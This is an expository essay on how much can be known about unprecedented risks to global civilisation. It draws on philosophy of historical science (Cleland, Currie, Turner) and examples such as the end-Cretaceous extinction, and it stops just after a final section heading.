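# Risks to Civilisation Without Historical Precedent: What Can Be Learned and How

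## Risks without precedent and the systems they threaten

Risks to civilisation without historical precedent are dangers that could bring down the present worldwide society, or end the human species, in ways that no earlier people lived through. People study these risks because almost everyone now depends on global systems. Grain, fuel, medicine, money and messages travel through ports, pipelines, banks, cables and satellites. No earlier society had a comparable network, and nobody has seen this one fail completely. Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge, consider what can be known about such a failure in advance, although engineers, ecologists and historians supply most of the evidence.

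An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he includes "unrecovered collapse", in which people survive but permanently lose much of their economic and technological ability. Philosophers still debate the details. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

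A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, whether or not recovery is possible. The threshold for serious harm is a matter of convention. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a short guide from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, excludes a disaster that kills 10,000 people and includes one that kills 10 million, but sets no exact threshold between them. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case climate change, sets a far higher threshold. It requires the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some writers use "existential" and "global catastrophic" as synonyms. The distinction is useful because humanity has records of many disasters from which it recovered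 but can have none of its own extinction.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have long divided risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the same division to the largest risks. The hazard is the source of danger, exposure is the people or things it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. Liu and colleagues express risk as the product of the three. The formula is not much use for calculation because nobody has units for vulnerability, but it shows that there is no risk if any factor is zero, and that a modest hazard can produce a large risk when exposure and vulnerability are high.

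The hazard in a solar storm is an eruption on the Sun that throws magnetised gas at the Earth and disturbs the planet's magnetic field. The changing field drives electric current through long conductors. In 1700 there were no power lines, so people would have seen bright auroras, but their mills and wells would have kept working. The same storm today would push current into transmission lines that cross continents, and into the transformers at their ends. Exposure has grown from almost nothing to most of the inhabited world. Vulnerability is separate from exposure, and depends on the design of the grid and on how much else stops when the power does. Liu and colleagues give centralised, uniform national grids as an example of a vulnerability to solar flares. Stocking spare transformers reduces that vulnerability without changing the hazard or the exposure.

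Some of the damage from an extreme solar flare would not depend on electrical wiring. The philosopher Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, describes a flare that would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any one time, disable every satellite and temporarily remove the ozone layer. People in 1700 had no airliners or satellites, but losing the ozone layer would have harmed them too. Evidence from past flares could therefore help in assessing the harm from ozone loss, but not the harm to aircraft and satellites.

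For most of the dangers that people discuss, the condition of the target system matters as much as the hazard itself. The target system is the thing whose failure is under study, which here is the present worldwide civilisation or a large part of it. For some hazards, though, its condition hardly matters. Liu and colleagues concede that a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable would kill everyone, however well they had prepared.

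### New hazards and new targets

People call a risk unprecedented when the hazard is new or when an old hazard has a new target. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* contrasts new hazards, such as nuclear weapons and engineered organisms, with the asteroids and supervolcanoes that have threatened humanity throughout its existence. The solar storm is an old hazard with a new target. Infectious disease is also much older than our species, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that travel, trade in food and city life had grown dramatically, so a new disease could quickly infect a large fraction of the world's population.

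Old hazards are easier to learn about than new ones because they have left a record. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a comparison of solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and artificial intelligence, suggests that the possible effects of the first three are better understood, partly because they have precedents. But a hazard's history supplies only one of the factors that multiply to give the risk. A complete list of eruptions over the last million years would give a fair idea of the chance of another, but not of what it would do to countries that import their grain.

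### Three features of the present target

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give the usual argument that the systems under threat are new: people are "interconnected and interdependent as never before", and their technology is unprecedented in power and scale. Such arguments rest on three features.

One such risk is global engineering, human action powerful enough to alter conditions across the whole planet, by design or as a side effect. Climate change is the clearest example of a side effect, since people burned fuel for heat and motion and changed the atmosphere as a result. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, estimate that the world economy has grown nearly twentyfold since the 1950s, and that the flow of resources out of nature and of waste back into it has grown about sevenfold. A deliberate example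 would be cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Liu and colleagues list this as a possible source of new vulnerability, because even a temporary interruption could do serious harm, as the warming that the particles had held back would return fast.

Interconnectedness means that distant parts of a system depend on one another, so both help and harm can spread between them. World trade has grown about fivefold over the same decades, according to Homer-Dixon and colleagues. A country that imports most of its wheat has enough in ordinary years, even when its own harvest fails, but runs short when exporters close their ports. *Globally Critical Infrastructure* gives a name to the systems where this dependence is greatest, which are physical or virtual systems whose loss would debilitate many countries in several regions at once.

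The remaining feature is fast information exchange. A price, a rumour, a faulty software update or a laboratory method can now spread around the world before anyone has checked it. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile for pest control and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open scientific literature, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The article could alert vaccine designers, but anyone who wanted a weapon could also read it.

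Homer-Dixon and colleagues instead treat speed as part of connectivity and add another trend, the growing sameness of crops, technologies and institutions. This addition seems important because when farmers everywhere plant the same few varieties, one crop disease can ruin harvests in places that have no dealings with each other. They argue that sameness and connectivity also reinforce each other, since connected markets spread a single way of doing things, and shared practices make it easier to connect.

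### How the features combine

The combination of these features is more plausibly new than any one of them, since each has some precedent. Ancient cities imported grain, and the telegraph carried news across oceans in the nineteenth century.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that most past crises were less than global, so a society in serious trouble could rebuild using the substantial resources that remained outside the affected area. A change in the climate or the oceans affects the whole planet, including those who might otherwise have helped. When regions depend on one another, failure can also spread between them in a cascade, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail. For example, a port closes, a factory elsewhere runs out of parts, and a hospital somewhere else runs out of what the factory made. When trouble develops quickly, people have less time to notice and correct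 it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues add that densely connected systems are harder for their managers to see into and give them more decisions than they can handle well.

The chance of total collapse depends heavily on whether regions can fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten regions each have an independent one-in-ten chance of collapse in a given century. The chance that all ten collapse in that century is one in ten billion. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared cause that would bring down all ten, the chance of total collapse rises to about one in a thousand, ten million times what it was. The chance for any one region rises only from 10 per cent to about 10.1 per cent, so a historian who counted regional collapses would see almost no difference between the two cases.

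Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that connections also help with repair, because undamaged regions can send what a damaged one lacks. Links to the rest of the world mostly help when a shock strikes one place, but they are much less useful when it strikes everywhere at once or travels along the links themselves. A connected world may therefore suffer fewer local disasters than a divided one but run a greater risk of a global disaster. If so, a long record of successfully repaired local failures would be a poor guide to that risk.

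The claim that the world has crossed into a new condition is not yet very firmly established. *Synchronous failure* offers a conceptual framework and illustrates it with the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009, which is a narrow base. It also acknowledges that the Great Depression and the Second World War were truly global, so today's risks must differ from earlier ones partly in degree. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* is also careful, reporting that others have "asserted" that today's systemic risk exceeds anything seen before.

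### No track record

Bostrom argued in 2013 that because humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, such dangers are unlikely, other things being equal, to cause human extinction in the next hundred. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a numerical limit for this risk, for natural causes only. But humans are now creating new dangers, which Bostrom calls "threats we have no track record of surviving", and our long past gives no strong grounds for confidence that we will survive them.

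This only removes one reason for confidence. To show that the danger is large, Bostrom needs separate arguments about particular technologies, and much of his work consists of them. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further when they write that previous survival is "no longer a reason to expect our continued survival". That seems too strong. People still live in almost every climate and can eat almost anything, which gives some reason to expect that they would survive hazards resembling the old ones. The grid, the ports and the payment systems have no comparable history. Nuclear weapons have some track record, since humanity has lived with them since 1945, but eight decades is a short period in which to judge a danger that might strike once in several centuries.

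### Sudden blows and slow collapse

The risks discussed so far have mostly been identifiable events, such as an asteroid impact, a war or a virus. Liu and colleagues criticise research on existential risk for concentrating on these "one-hit-KO" events, and they propose an additional category of "boring apocalypses". In these, a society weakens over a long period, perhaps because its institutions fail to act, its fisheries and forests shrink, or its people stop trusting what officials tell them. Eventually it cannot absorb a shock that a healthier society could. They note that past civilisations often declined slowly and from several causes at once.

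Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe a related mechanism, the "long fuse big bang". Stress builds up gradually while a system goes on working, and once the stress exceeds the system's capacity to cope, its behaviour changes abruptly. The event that people remember as the cause may have added only a little to the stress that had already built up.

Slow and cascading collapses are difficult to study. Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters, but a slow collapse has no agreed date. Its trigger may also have occurred many times before without causing harm, so a count of past triggers would suggest safety even just before a collapse.

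Liu and colleagues think that these indirect paths are potentially more likely than the spectacular ones. They may be right, but they only classify the paths and give examples, without estimating how likely any of them is. Bostrom observes that one would expect even a completely collapsed civilisation to rebuild eventually, so anyone who calls a collapse existential needs to explain why recovery would not occur. The lack of unaffected neighbours might be part of the explanation, but it would slow rebuilding rather than prevent it. A slow collapse could easily be a global catastrophe, but it is much harder to show that it would be an existential one.

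### Why novelty alone proves little

A sceptic may object that every event is new in some respect, so if novelty alone made experience useless, nobody could learn anything from the past. A farmer who sows this spring faces a combination of weather, prices and pests that has never occurred before, and still does well to rely on experience. Besides, most novelties turn out to be harmless. Before the first atomic bomb test there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. Some novelties make people safer. As Bostrom noted, a society with rockets has a good chance of diverting an asteroid if it sees one coming in time. Earlier societies could not have tried.

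The sceptic is right that something unprecedented is not necessarily dangerous, and writers who treat the two as the same have no answer to this. The sceptic's list of harmless novelties is less persuasive, because most of the inventions on it could not have ruined the whole world even at their worst. Their good record is therefore little evidence about the few that could. Nuclear explosions did not ignite the atmosphere, but until someone had worked out why they could not, it was sensible to want to see the reasons.

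A difference matters if it affects how the system could fail. Doubling the weight of the lorries that cross a bridge matters in a way that repainting it does not. Similarly, a change in civilisation is relevant if it alters the hazard, the exposure, the vulnerability or the means of recovery, and it can take work to find out whether it does. Some people thought particle accelerators posed a new danger until others observed that cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energy densities. This is reassuring if the danger depends on energy density, but Bostrom pointed out that it might depend on something else, and that an experiment might combine the relevant factors in a new way.

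An earlier epidemic, a fallen empire or a regional blackout is a partial analogue, a past or smaller case that resembles the target system, here the present worldwide civilisation, in some relevant respects and differs in others. For every such case, the questions are which of its features carry over to the target system and how anyone could tell.

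## How scientists learn about one-of-a-kind targets

Scientists usually find out what carries over from one case to another by comparing many cases, or by taking a system apart and testing the pieces. Currie doubts that either method will reveal much about existential risks. He starts from a field's "epistemic situation", meaning the obstacles to knowledge and the resources its researchers have for overcoming them. Fruit fly biologists can breed thousands of flies and change one gene at a time. Researchers testing drugs on people are not allowed to do anything so invasive, so they run randomised trials instead. Researchers studying the collapse of worldwide civilisation have only one civilisation, which they cannot take apart, and they do not know all the ways it could fail.

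### Counting cases

An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do this for worldwide civilisations, because there is only one. Currie finds it plausible, at least at first sight, that researchers need several examples of something to form a theory of it, and so have too little data on a unique target. The shortage is worst for new hazards because, unlike old ones, they have left no record.

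Even with plenty of past cases, someone would have to decide which to count. A reference class is the set of cases in which people count how often an outcome occurred, to estimate its probability in a new case. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many such sets, and these give different estimates. In 1876 the logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and asked how likely he was to reach sixty-one. The death rates among Englishmen of fifty and among consumptives give different answers.

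The choice of comparison group could greatly change an estimate of the risk to civilisation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 100 recorded farming states broke up within a century, but only 1 of 50 industrial states did. The present civilisation depends on both farms and industry, so its chance of breaking up within a century might be 30 per cent or 2 per cent. The group that fits it best, worldwide industrial civilisations, has one member and no failures.

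One proposed way to choose comparable cases is to match them only on features that affect the outcome. An estate agent valuing a house looks up sales of houses with the same number of bathrooms and ignores the colour of the owner's eyes. This works because thousands of sales show that bathrooms affect the price and eye colour does not. There is no such record for civilisations, so researchers need some understanding of how civilisations fail before they can choose the relevant features, but counting past cases was meant to provide that understanding. They can use a broad class with many members that differ from the target, or a narrow class with hardly any members.

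### Modelling something unique

It may still be possible to model a unique target, because whether something is unique depends on how it is described. Every house is unique if the description includes the scratches on the floor. The present world economy is the only one of its kind, but it is also a network of institutions that lend to one another, and there have been many such networks. A broader description covers more cases by leaving out details, which is harmless only if those details don't affect the failure being studied.

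A one-of-a-kind target may also have familiar parts, which scientists can study using laws they have tested elsewhere. Nineteenth-century astronomers had only one solar system to study. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune. They didn't need other solar systems for comparison because they had already tested Newton's law of gravitation on other bodies. The philosopher Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, also describes how the same approach failed with Mercury. Its orbit also differed from the prediction, so astronomers searched for a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which they named Vulcan. No such planet existed, and the orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

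A model built from familiar parts can work for a target nobody has seen before, as long as the parts behave in the new setting as they did in the old one. Engineers know a great deal about individual transformers, pumps and ships, and economists know something about individual banks, but they know much less about how all of these would behave if they were failing together.

### Wild systems

In *Newton on Islandworld*, the philosophers Currie and Walsh offer a way to describe systems in which knowledge of the parts is hard to get and hard to use. They imagine a planet with one continent and many islands, where three laws determine how many species live on an island. Islands have more species if they are larger, closer to the equator or closer to the mainland. To test the law about size, a scientist should compare islands that differ in size but are equally far from the equator and equally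 far from the mainland. Currie and Walsh call this isolation.

If every large island also lies near the mainland, scientists can't isolate the effect of size on the number of species from the effect of distance. Currie and Walsh call this obstacle interference. On a planet it may just result from unlucky geography, but in a complicated machine or an economy it usually arises because the parts affect one another. Scientists can still test whether the three laws together predict the number of species on many different islands.

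Earthquakes on Islandworld sometimes sink part of an island without killing off any species, which leaves the island smaller than its number of species would suggest. Currie and Walsh use "noise" in an unusual sense, to mean irregular shocks like this from outside the system. Noise makes tests less reliable, and because of it even laws that pass their tests will often predict badly elsewhere. They combine the two properties to get four kinds of system.

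| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Little interference** | Tame: many chemical reactions | Noisy: animal behaviour |
| **Much interference** | Quiet: the motions of planets | Wild: ecosystems and economies |

These labels are relative, and a system may become less wild when someone invents a better instrument. Currie puts the systems involved in existential risk at the wild end. The extreme solar flare described earlier would disrupt trade, transport, health care and politics at once, and each would affect how the others responded. Scientists cannot study these interactions with a controlled experiment, because they cannot switch off the world's satellites for a month while holding everything else steady.

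Testing in combination does not solve this problem, because it needs a varied set of cases. Suppose that the number of species on an island equals *a* times its size, plus *b* times its nearness to the equator, plus *c* times its nearness to the mainland. To find *a*, *b* and *c*, a scientist needs at least three islands, plus a fourth to check the answer. A single island gives one equation with three unknowns, which infinitely many combinations of values satisfy. Wildness is therefore a bigger problem in a unique system than in a common one, such as a pond ecosystem, because scientists can compare many ponds.

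A civilisation changes over time, so each year gives researchers something like another case to study. But they have only observed it in years when it kept working, and its parts may be connected differently in a collapse. Some parts are fairly easy to study on their own. Engineers can test a transformer on a bench, for example, but it is harder to work out how the failure of a thousand transformers would affect everything else.

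### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

The remaining obstacle is second-order uncertainty, which means not knowing which risks exist or which questions to ask. This differs from not knowing how likely a known risk is. Someone can be very unsure about the chance of a nuclear war and still know that it belongs on a list of threats to humanity. In 1974, two chemists worked out that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Before then, probably nobody would have put those gases on such a list.

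Ordinary scientific testing often begins with a list of possible explanations and eliminates them one by one. This is reliable only if the right explanation is on the list. If scientists divide all of the probability among five explanations, they leave none for a sixth that nobody has thought of, and eliminating four will make the fifth look nearly certain even if it is false. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whose work Currie draws on, argues that a theory's success is a reason to believe it only if scientists have surveyed the alternatives well, and that they usually have not.

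The problem also affects the organisation of research. Researchers in a field normally know which specialists they need, but Currie points out that it is unclear which disciplines will matter for existential risk. Systematic methods can widen a list of risks, but no method can show that the list is complete.

### Inference from traces

Palaeontologists, geologists and archaeologists also study things that happened once, in systems at least as wild and often with very little evidence, yet they have found out a great deal. Currie suggests that people who study existential risk should learn from how they did it.

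The most familiar method is to infer past events from traces, which are present remnants such as fossils or sediment layers. According to Cleland, this research has two stages, which may repeat many times. Scientists first come across a puzzling set of traces and propose rival explanations. They then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that would rarely settle the question alone but, combined with the others, shows that one or more of the explanations account for the evidence better than the rest.

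This relies on the principle of the common cause, which is that a single cause is usually the best explanation when several things occur together that would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. Cleland justifies the principle by a fact about the physical world that the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. *When Glaciers Prophesy*, a conference paper on prediction in historical science, explains it with a baseball. A ball thrown towards a window may not break it. If the window does break, there will be glass on the floor, a hole in the frame and a ball in the room, and a detective needs only some of these to work out what happened. Cleland concludes that scientists who study the past have an advantage in evidence over those who do experiments.

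### The end of the Cretaceous

Her main example is the extinction about 66 million years ago that killed all the dinosaurs except the birds. Before 1980, palaeontologists had considered climate change, massive volcanic eruptions, disease, a nearby exploding star, a meteorite impact, and even the idea that whole groups of species grow old and die. No evidence strongly favoured any of these, and many palaeontologists suspected they would never know the cause.

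In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in the sediment that marks the end of the Cretaceous period. Other teams found the same excess around the world, with levels at some North American sites a thousand times higher than normal. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre with the iron when the planet formed. Many meteorites contain far more of it, so an impact would explain the layer.

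Volcanologists replied that eruptions also bring up material from deep in the Earth, and that vast lava flows in India were about the right age. The iridium had still reduced the serious candidates to two, because disease and the others could not explain it.

Researchers next asked what an impact would have left behind that eruptions would not. Field studies cast doubt on whether volcanoes could spread iridium over the whole planet. More importantly, the same sediments contained grains of quartz with sets of parallel fractures that crossed one another. Fracturing quartz in this way takes enormous pressure, and scientists had found such grains only at meteor craters and nuclear explosion sites. They looked for them around large volcanoes and found none. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age, roughly 180 kilometres across, on the coast of Mexico.

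Invented numbers can show how two traces strongly favoured one of the six explanations. In this example, all six start with equal chances. The iridium layer has a 50 per cent chance of forming after either an impact or great eruptions, and a 1 per cent chance under each of the other four explanations. Finding the layer raises impact and volcanism to about 48 per cent each and leaves the other four with about 4 per cent between them. If the fractured quartz is a hundred times as likely after an impact as under any other explanation, finding it too raises the chance of an impact to about 99 per cent. A trace is useful if it is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals, however many times the event has happened. The calculation also has the weakness already mentioned, because it gives no probability to a seventh explanation that nobody has proposed.

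Scientists could link the dinosaurs' extinction to an asteroid without comparing it to similar extinctions, because the evidence lay in quartz and iridium, which they could study elsewhere. They could interpret the fractures in the quartz partly because they had seen what nuclear tests do to rock. A bomb differs from an asteroid in most ways, but it produces the same sort of pressure. So even the best-known success of trace evidence depended on a partial analogue.

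The quartz is evidence of an impact. To show that the impact caused the extinction, geologists also have to show that the fossils disappear at the right level in the rock, and give a believable explanation of how an impact could kill animals thousands of kilometres away. They still argue about how much the Indian eruptions contributed.

### Links, tools and analogues

In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, Currie thinks philosophers have neglected reasoning that connects one past event with another. One example is the extinction of the moa, flightless birds up to three metres tall that lived in New Zealand. Bones show that moa existed, and the remains of sweet potatoes, flax baskets and Polynesian rats show that people arrived. Neither set of remains shows directly that people wiped out the birds. Researchers infer this from the dates and from what they know about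 hunting, forest burning and the damage that rats do. Connecting the two events gives a stronger account than either set of remains would support separately.

The New Zealand case is unusually clear because the islands were so remote that any new land mammal must have come with people. In North America, wolves and other animals arrived as part of the same general movement as humans, and the climate was changing too, so it is much harder to say what killed the mammoths. In Currie and Walsh's terms, New Zealand had less interference. Currie is confident that people caused the extinction of the moa, but thinks it is probably false that they were the main cause of every such extinction elsewhere. Generalising from the case that is easiest to study can therefore mislead.

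Historical scientists also build tools for the particular problem they are studying and borrow freely from other fields. Currie calls them "methodological omnivores". They can get new evidence from old finds, for example by using a new scanning technique on a bone collected a century ago.

Analogues are another source of evidence. Kiwis' bird ancestry explains their feathers and eggs, but not why they hunt for grubs at night by smell and touch. To explain that, biologists look at badgers and rodents, which live in a similar way but are not close relatives. Currie distinguishes analogues from trace evidence, which depends on a causal chain from the past event to the present object. An inference from an analogue needs no such chain, because it depends on similar processes having shaped two things independently.

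This partly answers how anyone could tell which features carry over. Comparing kiwis with badgers helps explain the kiwi's senses, because both animals have to sense their surroundings on a dark forest floor, but it doesn't help explain the kiwi's eggs. An analogue must share the process that produced the feature being studied, and nothing in the target can stop that process from working. For example, a hospital whose generator runs out of fuel in a regional blackout is good evidence of how long a hospital's fuel would last in a worldwide blackout, because generators burn fuel at the same rate in both. It is poor evidence of how long the hospital would wait for a tanker, because in a regional blackout tankers come from places that still have power.

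Analogues also need to be independent of one another. Biologists check that a shared trait evolved separately, since otherwise it may only show that two animals had a common ancestor. Similarly, if twenty countries have a banking crisis in the same year after buying the same securities, a researcher does not have twenty independent cases. As countries copy one another's technology and institutions, there are more apparent analogues but fewer independent ones.

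### Lost traces

Scientists succeeded in the end-Cretaceous case, but critics doubt that it is typical. Derek Turner, a philosopher of palaeontology, replied to Cleland in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005). He accepts for the sake of argument that past events leave more than enough effects to determine what happened, but argues that scientists may still be unable to find and read those effects well enough to choose between rival hypotheses. Turner later gave the example of dinosaur hearts. If fossilisation destroyed all of them, historical scientists can do nothing about it, because they cannot manufacture the smoking gun they are looking for.

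Currie replies that the pessimist makes two mistakes. The first is assuming that all knowledge of the past comes from traces, when links between events, analogues and simulations also contribute. The second is betting that the supply of traces will not improve. Scientists often can't tell what will count as evidence until they start investigating, and they have repeatedly learned to get information from things that earlier generations thought uninformative. Currie borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who imagined a ball rolling to the bottom of a smooth bowl. The ball ends in the same place wherever it started, so its final position can't show where it began. Ben Jeffares, another philosopher, answered that a real bowl may be dusty, so the ball would leave a track. Complete loss of information is easy to imagine in a simple, sealed system, but such systems are rare in nature.

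The reply works against blanket pessimism, but it is less useful to anyone with a particular question. Currie accepts this and settles for what he calls "imprecise-optimism". He expects historical scientists to learn many important things, but does not claim to know which. Palaeontologists can accept that because they can move to another question when one proves hopeless. People who study existential risk are less free to do so. If the most important question is whether a collapsed civilisation could restart its industry, it helps little that researchers will probably learn something interesting about another topic.

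Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, adds that the evidence available depends heavily on how scientists produce, look after and manage their data, as well as on decay. This is more hopeful for the study of civilisation than for the study of dinosaurs, because power companies and banks often have near-failures, and people can choose to keep the records.

### From the past to the future

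A catastrophe that has not happened has left no traces. Cleland's defence of historical science rests on the fact that the present contains records of the past but none of the future. This asymmetry, which helps geologists, makes forecasting harder. For example, someone who finds a broken window can trace the damage back to the ball, but someone who sees the ball in the air cannot be sure that the window will break.

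Scientists cannot predict a future event by searching for a decisive trace, as they sometimes can when explaining a past one. The only decisive evidence of a worldwide collapse would be the collapse itself. Some traces are still useful, because the causes of a future event may already exist. A crack in a bridge, for example, is a trace of past strain and also a reason to expect trouble. But it shows only that one kind of failure has become more likely, and many cracked bridges stand for decades.

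Scientists can also reason about how one event would lead to another in a future catastrophe, but the reasoning is weaker than it is for past events. They can argue that if the power failed for a month the water pumps would stop, and that if the pumps stopped people would leave the cities. In the case of the moa, researchers had separate evidence that people arrived and that the birds died out, so they were working out what happened in between. For a future event, the outcome is only imagined. A vivid account of a chain of events can easily hide how unlikely the whole chain is. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of only about 33 per cent, although every step seems likely.

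Partial analogues transfer best from past targets to future ones. The comparison between the badger and the kiwi never depended on the direction of time, because neither animal is an ancestor of the other. Likewise, a past blackout can be an analogue of a future blackout just as it can of another past one. Building tools for the particular problem and using present evidence to rule out mechanisms that could not operate also work as well for future targets as for past ones.

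Forecasters lack the correction that new evidence gives historical scientists. The Alvarez team could publish a bold idea and wait for others to find quartz that supported or undermined it. Someone who warns of a collapse may wait for centuries, and if people act on the warning and nothing happens, both believers and sceptics can claim they were right. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, argues that Cleland underrates the role of prediction in historical science, and that some important work there involves no smoking gun. If so, the contrast between studying the past and studying the future is less sharp than her account suggests. Even so, a geologist's prediction is normally about what is in the ground, so someone can check it by digging.

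### Hot and cold searches

Currie argues that researchers need to look beyond familiar ideas because the normal methods work so badly on one-of-a-kind targets. He describes research as a search through a space of possible solutions. In a cold search, researchers methodically examine solutions close to what they already believe, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. The names come from molecules, which move more when hot.

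Most people asked what follows 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, because they expect odd numbers. Someone searching more widely might notice that the numbers could be one followed by the odd primes, which makes the next 11, or the decimal digits of 359 divided by 2,645, which makes it 2. Currie measures a person's creativity by how likely they are to try solutions like these, which are far from what they expected beforehand. A community is creative if its members together are likely to try a wide range of solutions. Even cautious researchers may do this as a group if they start from very different assumptions. A group of adventurous researchers may still learn nothing if they keep no record of their failures.

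Currie gives the classification of dinosaurs as an example of a field warming up. For over a century palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups, and fitted each new fossil into one or the other. In 2017 a reanalysis of many features produced a different family tree. Critics defended the old tree but could not show that it was clearly better. With the basic division in doubt, researchers could consider explanations they would previously have ruled out.

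He blames the incentives of modern science for keeping most fields cold. Following Stanford, he describes how professional scientists came to depend on the approval of their peers, how governments began after the Second World War to fund specific projects reviewed by other scientists, and how large laboratories left junior researchers with little say over what they studied. The head of such a laboratory who tries something radical also risks the careers of everyone in it. Jobs are scarce as well. A 2017 editorial in *Nature* reported that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post. This gives researchers good reason to choose projects that are sure to produce something publishable. Interdisciplinary work tends to appear in less prestigious journals, and scientists may lose the respect of colleagues just for seriously examining a disreputable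 idea.

These pressures are real, but Currie calls his argument informal and his list of causes speculative. He does not measure how conservative science is, and he cites a model by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggesting that more competition may not always produce more caution. His remedies are mostly experiments already under way, such as grants for exploratory work and journals that publish any sound result, and he leaves others to find out whether they help.

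Mike Schneider, a philosopher of physics, has raised a more basic objection: it is unclear how creativity in Currie's sense relates to the health of a field. He cites the physicist Carlo Rovelli's complaints about fundamental physics, where data are also scarce and the big questions unresolved. Rovelli thinks that many theorists there have been too ready to discard established knowledge and try one unsupported idea after another, with little success. If he is right, a field can have the shortage of evidence that Currie describes and still suffer from too much hot searching. Physicists disagree about Rovelli's diagnosis, but Schneider's objection requires only that such a field be possible. Currie had already conceded that his definition does not distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one.

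I think the objection counts more against Currie's general conclusion than against a narrower one. Second-order uncertainty is a good reason for a hot search, since a danger missing from the list may be the one that matters, and adding a silly candidate does little harm. Once a danger is on the list, much of the work is methodical. To find out how long a country could feed itself without imported fuel, someone has to count the tractors, the fuel tanks and the days until harvest. Existential risk research needs some people for each kind of work, but Currie's argument does not show how many should do each.

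### Productive and idle speculation

Wide searches produce a lot of speculation, so it would help to know which of it is worth having. Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, proposes to judge speculation by its function, whereas people often call a hypothesis speculative when the evidence for it is weak. On this account, a hypothesis is speculative if someone puts it forward to open up new research, help build a theory or an experiment, show that something is possible, or connect separate bodies of knowledge. Suppose fossils show a species dying out just as grassland replaced forest. The guess that this change killed the species connects two sets of findings and gives palaeontologists something to check, such as whether the animal's teeth were suited to leaves or to grass.

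Speculation is idle if it fits the evidence but does not advance research. Currie adds a worse kind, egregious speculation, which sets research back by spreading misinformation or strengthening prejudices. Turner's example is a museum display of *Tyrannosaurus* fighting *Triceratops*, which shows visitors the fight they already expected to see. Scenarios of social collapse that closely resemble films deserve the same suspicion.

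In an essay on speculation about the deep past, Dresow observes that these labels describe results, so they are not much help to someone who must judge an idea before anyone has pursued it. He proposes that speculation should represent the data faithfully, avoid reinforcing unsupported ideas, agree with well-established results and assume no more than it needs to. He thinks scientists should never relax the first two requirements but may sometimes relax the others.

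Dresow compares two extravagant hypotheses about the distant past. In 2011 the palaeontologist Mark McMenamin suggested that an enormous squid-like animal had arranged a group of fossil skeletons in Nevada. The animal would have been some 30 metres long, when no known relative of the time exceeded one metre, and most experts thought the bones were an ordinary bonebed. Few scientists took the idea seriously, and they could have done little with it except look for traces of the animal. The other hypothesis was a response to David Raup and Jack Sepkoski, who had found signs in a large fossil dataset that extinctions recurred about every 26 million years. Others suggested that an unseen companion of the Sun, named Nemesis, was sending comets towards the Earth at those intervals. Scientists had more reason to consider this idea because, if the pattern was real, it was striking and no known process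 on Earth would explain it. Dresow admits that reputation also affected how the ideas were received, since Raup and Sepkoski were much more eminent than McMenamin.

By these standards, it is productive to suggest that telephone networks and stock exchanges might fail together if satellites stopped sending time signals. Engineers can find out which of them have backup clocks and how long the clocks stay accurate, and this is worth doing even if the whole scenario is improbable. The suggestion that some unknown technology might one day destroy civilisation may well be true, but it is idle because nobody would know what to look at next.

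Currie also worries about how the public will respond to speculation about existential risk. People may take an early guess too seriously and act rashly, or may stop believing researchers after several false alarms. But researchers cannot wait for certainty. Currie compares the field with conservation biology, whose practitioners often have to advise on how to save a species before they are satisfied with the evidence. They can at least see afterwards whether the species survived, and astronomers could search the sky for Nemesis, which they have not found. Researchers who speculate about the collapse of civilisation can usually check only the separate steps of a scenario, so a scenario is more useful the more of its steps can be tested before a collapse.

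## What humanity's survival so far can show

Humanity has never died out, which is evidence about the risk of extinction even if nobody can describe how extinction would happen. Engineers call this kind of record zero-failure data. If a pump has run for ten years without breaking down, an engineer can conclude without opening it that it is probably not the kind that breaks down every week. The same reasoning supports a fairly strong conclusion about natural dangers to the human species but a very weak one about dangers to modern civilisation.

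### From survival to a limit on risk

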